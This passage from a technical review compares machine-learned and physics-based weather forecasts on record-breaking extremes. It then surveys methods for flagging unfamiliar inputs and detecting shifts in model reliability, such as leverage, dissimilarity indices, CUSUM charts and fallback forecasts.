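The learned ensembles also had smaller errors than the uncorrected physics ensemble when Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble averages. On record-breaking heat, the root mean squared error was 1.4 to 2.9 °C for the two learned models and the corrected ensemble, depending on lead time, and 2.8 to 4.1 °C for the uncorrected physics ensemble. This comparison selects cases by outcome, but it avoids the mismatch with HRES because all its forecasts are averages.

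On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than every member of the physics ensemble predicted, even in the forecast issued 12 hours earlier. The learned models, especially WeatherGen, gave temperatures near the actual one a substantial probability. The physics ensemble is known to vary too little near the ground, and the simple correction reduced its share of missed records to that of the learned models. This flaw may therefore explain much of the difference in missed records. The correction did not close the gap in Brier score.

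The advantage for heat also depends partly on the dataset used to score the forecasts. For 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records by this definition and the HRES analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead, but the learned models scored better at three and a half days, when it was daytime over most land.

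Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with observations from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% lower than the physics ensemble's three days ahead and 19% lower three and a half days ahead. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% lower. Both learned models still missed many station records completely, with 50% to 52% hotter than every ensemble member, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. A grid cell many kilometres wide smooths out local peaks, so any model at this resolution would probably miss some of these records.

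### Further beyond the record

A record can fall by a tenth of a degree or by five degrees. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore measured the margin in units of local variability:

d = (x − r) / s

Here x is the new value, r is the old record, and s is the standard deviation of that month's highest values from year to year. If s is 2 °C for July, then d = 2 means 4 °C above the record. The study used ERA5 records from 1979 to 2021 and tested forecasts for 2022 at two, five, seven and ten days ahead. The learned models were ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of the model behind WeatherGen.

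Their main score covers both the chance of passing a threshold and the amount by which the value passes it. For a threshold u, it is

score = ∫ (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz, for z from u upwards

where F(z) is the forecast chance of a value no higher than z, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if the actual value was no higher than z and 0 otherwise. Only the part of the forecast beyond the threshold counts, but every day counts, so false alarms raise the score. For cold records, the integral covers values below the threshold instead.

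The table gives the reduction in this score relative to ECMWF's physics ensemble, for forecasts two days ahead measured against ERA5. A negative figure means the learned model did worse. The last column gives the number of cases, counting each grid cell at each time as one case.

| Variable | At the old record | At d = 2 | Actual cases, at the record and at d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18% to 34% | 55% to 62% | 5,129 and 28 |
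| Cold | 34% to 41% | 20% to 42% | 1,665 and 203 |
| Wind | −29% to 19% | −37% for GenCast-mini, positive for the other three | 2,971 and 200 |

The learned models' strong heat result at d = 2 is weak evidence that they can forecast extreme heat when it occurs. It rests on 28 cases, some of which may belong to the same heat wave. The learned models also gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms, because the physics ensemble predicted heat that extreme about eight times too often. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but on the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics ensemble on a score covering the whole forecast.

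The evidence for extreme cold is better in this respect. On the 203 cases, WeatherNext 2 scored 0.379 °C, about half the physics ensemble's 0.737 °C. All four learned models improved on the actual cases.

For wind, the results vary by model and lead time. ArchesWeatherGen beat the physics ensemble at all four lead times, even at d = 2. At d = 2, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were nearly 5% worse than the physics ensemble ten days ahead. GenCast-mini was worse than the physics ensemble throughout.

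These results also depend on the reference. Against the HRES analysis, the three models trained only on ERA5 were generally worse than the physics ensemble just beyond the heat record, but mostly better further out. Van Velthoven and colleagues warn that part of the growing advantage for heat may come from a mismatch between the physics model's climate and ERA5's.

Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to face similar difficulties because they learn from the same historical data. Physics World reports that the team is now testing those models.

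### Cyclones and heavy rain

Neither reply covers tropical cyclones or rainfall. Wessel and colleagues say it is still unknown whether learned models can forecast such events beyond the historical record.

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones with winds of at least 64 knots. For 2025, they could score the forecast tracks of 41 storms. For about 90% of these storms, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave more weight to the true position than ECMWF's physics ensemble did. The operational version of GenCast did so for 78%. Both models tended to underestimate peak winds, while the physics ensemble's average bias stayed below 10%.

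These storms were strong, but Chalumeau and colleagues did not select them for being stronger than any in the training data, so the test is not directly comparable to the FourCastNet experiment. It does show that a probabilistic model can predict a storm's position well and still underestimate its strength. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, attributes part of the difficulty in predicting strength to coarse resolution, which also affects global physics-based models. Most models it tested had little or no ability to forecast rapid strengthening. Learned models with suitable statistical corrections did better, as did one trained specifically for extreme events.

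The evidence on rain comes mainly from individual events. Zhang and colleagues left rain out because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases. Messori and colleagues discuss Dubai and also the rain in Henan, China, in July 2021, which broke the national hourly record. GraphCast predicted the rain's location better than HRES did but underestimated the total, even in forecasts that started as the event began.

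### What the evidence supports so far

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers that compare learned or hybrid forecasts of extreme weather with physics-based ones. They conclude that learned models are mostly better at temperature extremes and cyclone tracks, while physics-based models tend to be better at the intensity of events and are still better at record-breaking events. However, only a handful of the papers cover record-breaking events, and nearly all of those tests use deterministic models. The review excludes preprints, so its conclusion about record-breaking events does not reflect the October replies.

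The replies provide independent tests of probabilistic models, which Messori and colleagues describe as largely lacking. The review also recommends checking forecasts against station observations, as Wessel and colleagues did for heat. The replies cover only 2022 and had not been peer reviewed, so they should not simply overrule the review. For heat, however, they seem the better guide to probabilistic models, while Zhang and colleagues remain a useful guide to how deterministic forecasts behave on record days.

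A domain of validity needs a stated bound on error, but most of these results show only that one model beat another. The results for heat come closest to providing one. One could state that, for record heat over land in 2022, the ensemble mean of WeatherGen or WeatherNext 2 had a root mean squared error below 3 °C up to five days ahead, measured against the HRES analysis. This global figure may not hold everywhere. In Australia and in the southern hemisphere outside the tropics, WeatherGen's Brier score for records was only 1% to 2% better than the physics ensemble's.

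The other entries are less precise.

| Conditions | Deterministic learned models | Probabilistic learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Heat just beyond the record | Forecasts too cool; ranking against HRES depends on the reference | Better than the physics ensemble up to five days ahead, on stations and the HRES analysis |
| Heat far beyond the record | Shortfall grows with the margin | Fewer false alarms, but too few actual cases to judge |
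| Cold beyond the record | Forecasts too warm; ranking depends on the reference | Better than the physics ensemble two days ahead against ERA5, even at d = 2 |
| Wind beyond the record | Forecasts too weak; HRES closer on observed records | Depends on the model, the margin and the lead time |
| Tropical cyclones | Good tracks, weak intensity; FourCastNet failed on hidden strong storms | Better tracks, peak winds too weak; extrapolation still open |
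| Rain beyond the record | Good in Dubai, totals too low in Henan | Still open |

The statement of where a model holds should also say what the model is used for. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a learned model on 100 years of simulated weather and used it to estimate how often severe heat waves occur. Its estimates were wrong even for events expected about once a decade. But its short-range forecasts were good enough to identify which runs of the physics-based simulation were heading for a heat wave, and concentrating on those runs gave accurate estimates for far rarer events.

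Users can't tell in advance which days will set records, but they can see the forecast chance of one. Over all cases in 2022, WeatherNext 2 predicted heat records about as often as they occurred in the HRES analysis, although errors in opposite directions can cancel out in that total. It would be more useful to report how often records fell on days when the model gave, say, a 20% to 30% chance of one.

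## Checking an input before the prediction is used

When a forecast includes the chance of a record, a weather service has some warning before the day arrives. Most models give no such warning, so a developer has to add a check that compares each new input with the training data or with the model's past behaviour, then either accepts the prediction or flags it as doubtful. Machine learning researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and chemists call it testing whether a case lies in the applicability domain.

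### Rules written in advance

The simplest check compares each input with a list of conditions. A road authority might flag every public holiday, every day with planned roadworks, and any hourly count above 1,800, the highest in the training data. This requires no other calculation, and a user can see at once why the program flagged an input.

Such a list covers only the conditions its author thought of. A rule for public holidays misses unusual working days such as 27 December. Rules about permitted ranges also miss odd combinations of values. For example, 1,700 vehicles at 3 a.m. is very strange, but the count and the hour are each within their permitted range.

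Range rules can also flag too many ordinary inputs when each input contains many values. Suppose a model uses 720 hourly counts, and the permitted range for each excludes only 0.1% of ordinary readings. If the counts were independent, 51% of ordinary inputs would break at least one rule (1 − 0.999⁷²⁰). Counts in neighbouring hours rise and fall together, so the true share would be lower, but probably still far above 0.1%.

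### Distance from the centre of the data

A single score for the whole input avoids this problem. The oldest is leverage, which comes from linear regression. Write the training inputs as a matrix X, with one row for each case and an extra column of ones for the constant. The leverage of a new input x is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

With only one input variable, this becomes

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

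where n is the number of training cases and x̄ is their mean. The leverages of the training cases always add up to p + 1, where p is the number of input variables, so their average is (p + 1)/n. The usual threshold is three times this average, 3(p + 1)/n.

Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand from the day's temperature, and its 100 training days have a mean temperature of 10 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C. The sum in the formula is then about 100 × 25, or 2,500, and the threshold is 3 × 2/100 = 0.06. A 30 °C day has leverage 0.01 + 400/2,500 = 0.17, so the check flags it. A 15 °C day has leverage 0.01 + 25/2,500 = 0.02, so it passes. Any day between about −1 °C and 21 °C passes.

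In a linear regression, the variance of the fitted value is the leverage times the variance of the noise. This describes how uncertain the fitted line is, but only if the true relation is a line. If people switch on air conditioning at 30 °C, demand may start to rise with temperature after falling at lower temperatures, and leverage does not measure the resulting error.

Leverage also misses gaps in the data. If the 100 training days were 50 winter days near 0 °C and 50 summer days near 20 °C, a 10 °C day would be at the mean and have the lowest possible leverage, 0.01, although no training day was near 10 °C.

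Mahalanobis distance is closely related:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the training inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the input variables vary together. With one input variable, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean, so the 30-degree day has a D of 4. Leverage equals 1/n + D²/(n − 1), so leverage and D rank cases in the same order.

Both scores can catch unusual combinations of values that range rules let through. For example, two neighbouring roads might have 8 a.m. counts with a correlation of 0.9. The Mahalanobis distance D is 2.1 if both counts are two standard deviations above average, but 8.9 if one is two above and the other two below. A developer can set the threshold so that, say, 95% of held-back ordinary cases fall within it.

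For a neural network that sorts images into classes, the usual version measures distance between the network's internal features instead of the raw inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a score that depends on the distance to the nearest class mean. Using several centres would also deal with the gap between winter and summer.

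### Distance from the nearest cases

Another way to find gaps is to measure how far the new input is from its nearest neighbours in the training data. The scores in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage, 2024) include the distance to the fifth-nearest case and the average distance to the nearest five. The 10-degree day between winter and summer gets a high score on both.

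Distance depends on the units, though, and on which inputs count. A difference of one hour may matter much more to a traffic forecast than a difference of one degree. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, therefore divide each input by its standard deviation and multiply it by its importance in the trained model, which they measure by how much the error grows when they shuffle that input. Their dissimilarity index is

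DI = distance to the nearest training case ÷ average distance between training cases

A DI of 0 means the new input is identical to a training case. A DI above 1 means the distance from the new input to its nearest training case is greater than the average distance between training cases.

To set a threshold for the dissimilarity index (DI), a developer divides the training data into groups called folds, as in cross-validation, which tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. The developer then calculates each training case's DI using only cases from other folds. The threshold is the highest of these values after removing outliers, defined as values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the 75th percentile. Places whose DI is at or below the threshold form the model's area of applicability, where the cross-validation error should hold on average.

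Meyer and Pebesma tested this on 972 simulated mapping tasks. In each, they trained a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) on 25 to 100 points in Europe to predict an invented quantity. They calculated this quantity from climate data, so they knew its true value everywhere. Prediction errors inside the area of applicability matched the cross-validation error on average, and errors outside were considerably larger. In one task with 50 training points, the root mean squared error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside it. The index was high in the Alps and on Norway's west coast, where the climate differed most from that of the training points.

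The threshold and the area both depend on how the folds are chosen. In another task, the 500 training points lay in clusters around 50 locations. With random folds, almost every point had a close neighbour in another fold, so the threshold was low, the area was small and the cross-validation error was 0.019. With each cluster kept in a single fold, the area was much larger and the error was 0.036. The true error was 0.022 inside the smaller area and 0.046 inside the larger one. Either area is reasonable if the user reads it with its own cross-validation error. For hourly traffic, random folds would compare 8 a.m. with 7 a.m. on the same day, so a developer forecasting whole new weeks should keep each week in one fold.

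A nearest-case score can make an input look familiar because of one stray training case. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, avoid this by estimating how densely the training data fill each region. Their method, kernel density estimation, places a small bump on every training case and adds up the bumps. The score for an input x is

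d = 1 − K(x) / max K(a)

where K is the estimated density and the maximum is over the training cases a. A score of 0 means that x is in the densest region. Their bumps have a limited width, so d is exactly 1 when no training case is close enough for its bump to reach x.

To set the cutoff, Schultz and colleagues repeatedly leave out clusters of data, train a model on the rest and record its errors on the missing cases. They label a case in-domain if the error is smaller than the typical error from always predicting the average outcome. They then choose the cutoff with the highest F1 score:

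F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of accepted cases that are truly in-domain, and recall is the share of in-domain cases that the check accepts.

A developer who wants fewer bad predictions can require higher precision, but the check may then reject more suitable inputs. Schultz and colleagues also labelled materials by chemical similarity in data on how atoms diffuse through metals. The best F1 came with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.80. Raising precision to 0.95 reduced recall to 0.20, so the check rejected four out of five suitable materials.

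Once a developer has set the cutoff, the check needs only the new input. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) describes models for 33 materials properties. Each model has this check built in and labels its predictions as in-domain or out-of-domain.

### Disagreement and past errors

The scores so far depend mainly on the training inputs. A developer can also train several models and see how much their predictions differ for the new input:

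s(x) = √( Σ (fᵢ(x) − f̄(x))² / (N − 1) )

where fᵢ(x) is the prediction of model i, f̄(x) is their average and N is the number of models. Khurshid and colleagues trained each model on a different random sample of the training data. Random forests provide this score almost for free because they already contain many trees. The formula doesn't supply a threshold, so a developer has to find one by comparing the score with errors on held-back cases.

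Models of the same form can make the same mistake. The tree ensembles, for example, would all predict a delay of nine minutes beyond the range of their data. In Meyer and Pebesma's task with 50 training points, the map of disagreement between 500 trees did not resemble the map of true errors, while the dissimilarity index correlated with the errors at 0.71.

More training data can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect from a model's uncertainty. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated how uncertain its parameters were. As they added training images, this uncertainty shrank and became less useful for detecting unfamiliar images. Similarly, models trained on a century of data from ordinary Wednesdays would agree closely about Wednesdays, and perhaps also about a holiday, even though their training data included no holidays.

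Past errors provide more direct evidence. Sutton, Boley and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science*, search a model's test results for simple rules that pick out cases with low error. The search looks for the rule with the greatest impact:

impact = share of cases covered × (overall error − error among covered cases)

Multiplying a rule's coverage by its reduction in average error discourages rules that cover only a few lucky cases. The invented road has an error of 40 on ordinary days and 400 on holidays, which make up 3% of days, so its average error is 50.8. The rule "not a public holiday" has an impact of 0.97 × (50.8 − 40), or about 10.5. A rule that selects August, which has 8% of days and an error of 30, has an impact of about 1.7.

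Sutton and colleagues applied the search to three models that predict formation energy, a measure of how stable a crystal is, for oxides of aluminium, gallium and indium. The models differ in how they describe a crystal's structure. The errors below are mean absolute errors in thousandths of an electronvolt per metal atom.

| Model | Error on all test materials | Share covered by the rule | Error among covered materials |
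|---|---|---|---|
| MBTR | 14.2 | 44% | 7.6 |
| SOAP | 14.1 | 78% | 11.7 |
| n-gram | 14.7 | 52% | 10.2 |

A crystal satisfies the rule for MBTR if it has at least 50 atoms in the repeating unit, an angle of no more than 98.83° between its two longest edges, and an average aluminium–oxygen distance of no more than 2.06 ångströms. Applying the rule reduced errors large enough to confuse the most stable structure with the next one from 12.8% of cases to 1.7%. The three models looked equally good on overall scores, but MBTR is clearly the best choice for crystals that satisfy its rule.

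The last two columns come from materials that Sutton and colleagues kept out of the search, so the improvement is not just from picking the luckiest rule. They also tested a poor model that used only chemical composition. Its error was 65.5 overall and 60.2 under its best rule, which suggests the search does not find a good domain where none exists.

In *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models*, Panapitiya and Saldanha (2023) used a model's worst predictions to find rules for excluding inputs. They trained a water-solubility model 1,000 times on different random parts of the data and scored each molecule by the average and variability of its errors. They treated the worst 20% as outliers and looked for properties on which the outliers had more extreme values than the rest. This produced 21 rules, such as a maximum of six rings in a molecule.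 Together, the rules excluded 10.6% of 1,641 new molecules and reduced the root mean squared error from 1.04 to 0.90, so the excluded molecules must have had an error of about 1.8, twice that of the others. Removing the same number of molecules at random made no difference.

These rules are based on measured errors, so they come closer to a domain of validity than any distance measure does. However, the search can only find regimes that occur in the test results. The METR-LA test period contains no federal holiday, so the search cannot produce a rule about holidays from it.

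### Comparing the checks

Khurshid and colleagues compared eight checks, one of them in four versions, on five public datasets covering house prices, the energy efficiency of buildings, abalone and wine. They used each check to sort the test cases from most to least familiar, then measured the share they could accept before the average error passed a set limit. The table gives this share for five of the checks, averaged over several regression models.

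| Check | California houses | Boston houses | Energy | Abalone | Wine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 48% | 68% | 75% | 67% | 53% | 62% |
| Leverage | 68% | 60% | 27% | 58% | 27% | 48% |
| Distance to fifth neighbour | 36% | 72% | 30% | 54% | 40% | 46% |
| Average distance to five neighbours | 33% | 69% | 33% | 50% | 45% | 46% |
| Angle to five neighbours | 5% | 10% | 62% | 5% | 32% | 23% |

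Ensemble disagreement did best on average, but leverage did much better on the Californian housing data, and distance to the fifth neighbour did slightly better on the Boston housing data. The paper also recommends Bayesian neural networks, which replace each fixed weight with a range of likely values. Such a network covered 68% of cases when used to check its own predictions and 45% when used to check those of other models. Khurshid and colleagues point out that a more accurate model covers more cases under any check, so the 68% is hard to compare with the figures in the table.

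They split each dataset 7:3 into training and test data without reserving any particular kind of case for testing. The comparison therefore shows which checks can rank ordinary cases by difficulty, but it is only weak evidence of how they perform in rare conditions.

Li and colleagues tested detectors of unfamiliar images by training a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showing it dogs. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar case a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Mahalanobis distance between the network's features had an AUROC of 0.537. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped.

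Detectors based on the network's confidence can reject familiar images that are ambiguous, for instance because they show two objects, and accept unfamiliar images that the network misclassifies with high confidence. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images.

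Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space improved detection with Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding these directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions that improved detection on one set of images made it worse on others. The best detector also depends on the familiar data, according to *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), so a ranking from one dataset may not apply to another.

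These image tests mostly concern new classes, which the network cannot label correctly. A traffic model can still forecast a holiday correctly, so a user cares more about whether the forecast will be badly wrong than whether the day is unfamiliar. *OODBench* (2026) describes a similar shift in image research, from detecting new classes to detecting failures of any kind.

### What the inputs cannot show

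Checks that use only the inputs can detect an input shift but not a pure relation shift, in which P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same. Any score calculated from X then has the same distribution as before, so a check that flags 2% of ordinary days will also flag 2% of the changed days. A check on recent counts alone therefore has little to detect on the eve of a holiday.

Schultz and colleagues deliberately created an extreme case by shuffling the outcomes in a dataset while leaving the inputs unchanged. The model could no longer learn anything, and its error was high at nearly every distance from the training data. Its predictions were no more reliable for inputs in the densest region of that data than for inputs far outside it.

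Adding a holiday flag to the inputs lets a check distinguish holidays from other days, but different methods can give opposite results. Suppose a linear model uses only this flag, and its 600 training days include 20 holidays. Each holiday has a leverage of 1/20, or 0.05, which is above the threshold of 3 × 2/600 = 0.01, so a leverage check would flag every holiday. A nearest-case check would accept every holiday because it would find 20 identical training cases. Neither check measures whether 20 examples are enough for an accurate forecast.

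If the developer removed all holidays before training, the holiday flag is 0 in every training case. The model cannot have learned to use it, so its importance is zero. The dissimilarity index multiplies each input by its importance, so the flag would not affect the index, and Christmas would get the same score as any other day with similar counts. The simple rule "flag every public holiday" works better than the index here.

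There is also a limit on how well any detector can do when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Let p(x) and q(x) be their probability densities, and suppose the two kinds are equally common. The lowest possible error rate is

½ ∫ min(p(x), q(x)) dx

This is zero if p and q never overlap and 50%, the same as tossing a coin, if they are identical. The formula applies even to someone who knows p and q exactly.

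Developers usually have examples only of familiar inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when an algorithm can learn a good detector from those alone. They used the theory of probably approximately correct learning, which calls a task learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, will very probably get close to the best achievable result. They proved that detection is not learnable in several settings, including some where familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. When the two don't overlap, a detector built on a fully connected neural network is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite.

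The impossibility results depend on how varied the unfamiliar inputs may be. Fang and Li (2024), in a longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, note that some of the conditions behind these results may not hold in practice, and give other conditions under which detection is learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability. Roughly, they let the amount of data needed depend on the particular problem instead of requiring one amount to suffice for all problems. Several of the negative results then become positive.

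The theory gives developers reason to distrust any detector that is said to catch every unfamiliar condition, but much less reason to distrust one designed for a particular kind of change, such as counts above the recorded maximum.

### Does error rise with distance?

A more basic objection is that distance from the training data may be the wrong thing to measure. A good model should work on many inputs unlike its training data, so flagging them all would discard useful predictions. Li and colleagues argue that people often want a model to work on images from a new hospital, not just flag them as different. They also found that training a network to give uncertain predictions on unusual images reduced its accuracy on altered versions of ordinary images by more than 10%.

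Some researchers go further and argue that a model should handle every change that leaves the right answer the same, and that detectors should flag only new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) disagrees, because some of these changes damage an input so badly that the prediction should be discarded. It also acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on which changes a model should handle and which a detector should flag.

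Tests on materials data give some support for using distance to check an input. Schultz and colleagues tested 20 combinations of dataset and model. When they grouped cases by their density score, error generally rose as the cases became less similar to the training data, and in 16 of the 20 combinations a single cutoff perfectly separated the good groups from the bad ones. They warn that the choice of groups helped produce such clean results, and that choosing the cutoff on the same data used to test it can make it look better than it is.

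The results for individual cases are much weaker. F1 ranged from 0.65 to 0.95, and even the higher values can mislead. A random forest that predicts the temperature at which materials become superconducting had an F1 of 0.77. But its recall was 1.00 and its precision was 0.62, the same as the share of in-domain cases in the data, which means the best cutoff accepted practically every case. The same is true of 7 of the 20 combinations, where the score at its chosen cutoff did not help screen out bad predictions.

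In Meyer and Pebesma's results, too, the coarse distinction was more reliable than the fine one. Errors were much larger outside the area of applicability than inside it. But when Meyer and Pebesma used the dissimilarity index to estimate the error at each place inside the area, the estimates explained on average only 21% of the variation in the true error.

Different models can also have different errors at the same distance from their training data. In the road-delay example, the tree and the ReLU network were equally far from their training data at 2,400 vehicles an hour, but the tree's error was more than three times the network's. Schultz and colleagues found a similar difference in real data on the strength of steel. The best cutoff for grouped errors was 0.43 with one type of model and 0.88 with another, although the density score does not depend on the model.

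There is no single correct way to measure how far an input is from the training data. If a weather model can apply what it learned from Baghdad to a record-breaking day in London, the distance from London's past weather overstates the risk of a bad prediction, and a distance that ignores location would be a better guide.

The evidence supports using an input's distance from the training data as a rough warning that a prediction may be unreliable, at least for models trained on a single, fairly small dataset. The tests used random forests, linear models, support vector machines and small neural networks. They do not establish whether the warning works for time-series foundation models, whose users rarely have the pretraining data needed to measure the distance.

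A developer with held-back outcomes can check whether distance predicts a particular model's errors by plotting those errors against the DI. Meyer and Pebesma did this for the clustered training points and fitted a curve that gives the expected error at each DI. A user who needs errors below a certain limit can then accept only predictions with a low enough DI. With one set of folds, the curve reached a DI of 0.50. Ten sets, some of which left out larger and more distinct groups of data, extended it to 0.79. They had no errors to plot above 0.79, so the curve cannot give an expected error for more unusual inputs.

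## Noticing a change in conditions and responding to it

Checks on inputs can't detect a change that affects only the outcomes. Once outcomes start to arrive, a developer can also monitor the model's errors. One large error may be chance, but several in a row in the same direction probably mean that conditions have changed.

### Adding up the errors

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, turns this idea into a rule. Let eₜ be the latest error (forecast minus count), divided by the standard deviation of the model's errors on ordinary days. Every hour, a program updates a running total:

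Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

It raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h. On ordinary days the errors average zero, so subtracting k each hour keeps S close to zero. A second total, with the sign of the error reversed, detects forecasts that are too low.

Suppose k is 0.5 and h is 5, and on a holiday the forecast is too high by 3 standard deviations every hour from 6 a.m. S starts at zero and grows by 2.5 each hour, reaching 2.5 at 7 a.m., 5.0 at 8 a.m. and 7.5 at 9 a.m., when it first exceeds h and triggers the alarm. A forecaster who updates every hour can still correct the evening forecast, but a planner who set staffing and signal timings the day before learns of the problem when the morning rush would normally be ending.

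Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best k is half the size of the shift to be detected. The common choice of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation. For holiday errors of 3 standard deviations, a developer could set k to 1.5 and lower h to 2. The alarm would then come at 8 a.m., with no more false alarms than before, but the rule would be slow to detect smaller shifts.

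A chart that detects errors in both directions, with k at 0.5 and h at 5, gives a false alarm once every 465 readings on average, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. That is about once every 15 months with daily readings, or every 19 days with hourly ones. The figure assumes that errors are independent, but hourly traffic errors are not, so false alarms would be more frequent.

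Economists also use a cumulative-sum test that adds up errors from a fixed starting date without resetting at zero. Otto and Breitung (2020) note in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change* that this test is slow to detect a break. They instead add up errors backwards from the latest one, so a long stable period before the break does not weaken the evidence for it. The monitoring version of their test detected breaks with a much shorter delay.

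### Comparing batches of inputs

Outcomes sometimes arrive late or not at all. A developer can then compare a recent batch of inputs with an older one, using a two-sample test. For a single input, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two batches:

D = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

where F(x) is the share of values no higher than x. If the old batch is large and the new one has n values, a D above roughly 1.36/√n would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

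For a model that uses daily traffic totals, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can compare the last seven days with several years of records. It signals a change when D, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, exceeds 1.36/√7, or about 0.51. If a lockdown makes every day quieter than any day in the records, D is at least 3/7 (0.43) after three days and 4/7 (0.57) after four, so the test detects the change by the fourth day. One public holiday adds at most 1/7 to D. A batch of 28 days lets the test detect smaller changes, but it may then need eight days to detect the lockdown.

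When there are many inputs, a developer can train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier does better than guessing on held-back cases, the inputs have changed. Neither test measures whether the predictions have worsened, and neither can detect a pure relation shift.

Batch tests are useful when the meaning of the data changes. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a routine update to a hospital's records software can change the definition of a variable that a model uses. They recommend monitoring the model's inputs and outputs for statistical changes after a hospital installs a new system.

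### A rule for abnormal traffic

A single reading can be enough if the comparison is specific. Han, Abdel-Aty and Joo (2026), in *Arterial Network Traffic State Prediction with Connected Vehicle Data*, compare the current delay on a stretch of road with past delays there at the same time on the same day of the week. Their rule flags a delay x as abnormal when

x ≥ m + k × 1.4826 × MAD

Here m is the median of the past delays, and MAD (the median absolute deviation) is the median distance from m. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The main test used k = 2.

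Using medians prevents past incidents from hiding new ones. Suppose the past delays are 38, 40, 41, 43 and 90 seconds, and a crash caused the 90-second delay. The median is 41 and the MAD is 2, so the rule flags any delay above about 47 seconds. With a threshold of the mean plus two standard deviations, the cutoff would be 95 seconds, and the rule would miss another 90-second delay.

Han and colleagues applied the rule to 1,050 stretches of road in Florida, with a new reading every 15 minutes. It flagged 2.6% of delays and 4.5% of queue lengths in the test period as abnormal. They trained one network for abnormal conditions and another for normal ones, and used the latest reading to choose between them. The mean absolute error for delay was 10.7 seconds in abnormal conditions and 3.3 seconds in normal ones, compared with 11.8 and 3.7 seconds for a single network with the same inputs. Using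 two networks reduced the error in both conditions, but it was still about three times as large in abnormal traffic.

The rule flags only high values, so it would have treated an unusually empty road on Memorial Day 2024, which falls in the test period, as normal. The records also cover only 45 days, so each median is based on at most seven past values. Han and colleagues removed three of those days because a hurricane had left large gaps in the data. Monitoring can fail in the same way, because a storm that changes traffic may also cut off the readings.

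### Delay and the length of a regime

An alarm is useful only if the new regime lasts long enough after it. The table compares the delays in the examples above, along with the month and a half that the best retrained network in Bogotá took to adjust to the pandemic.

| Method | Delay | One-day holiday | Month-long disruption | Lasting break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar rule | None | Ready in advance | No date to list | No date to list |
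| Median rule | One 15-minute reading | Most of the day remains | Almost all remains | Almost all remains |
| Cumulative sum of hourly errors | Three hours | Too late for the morning | Almost all remains | Almost all remains |
| Test on seven daily totals | Up to four days | Over before an alarm | About 26 days remain | Almost all remains |
| Retraining | About six weeks | Over | Over | Most remains |

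Holidays need a calendar rule, because every other method responds only after part of the day has passed. When the date of a disruption isn't known in advance, a quick alarm can at least prompt someone to use another forecast. When the change is lasting, a few days' delay matters little, so a developer can use a slower test that gives fewer false alarms.

The median rule has the opposite problem when a change in conditions lasts. If its reference set is the last eight weeks, then after five weeks more than half of the values come from the new conditions. The median then moves to the new level, and the alarms stop even if nobody has corrected the model.

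### Falling back on a simpler forecast

One response to an alarm is to switch to a fallback, such as the table of past averages that Kreusel and colleagues tested, which counts holidays as Sundays. The table had a lower error than Chronos-2 without calendar features on holidays (MASE of 1.54 against 2.23), but a higher error on other days (1.09 against 0.64).

About 3.4% of the forecasts fall on holidays. Using the averages on those days and Chronos-2 on the rest gives an overall error of

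0.966 × 0.635 + 0.034 × 1.537 = 0.67

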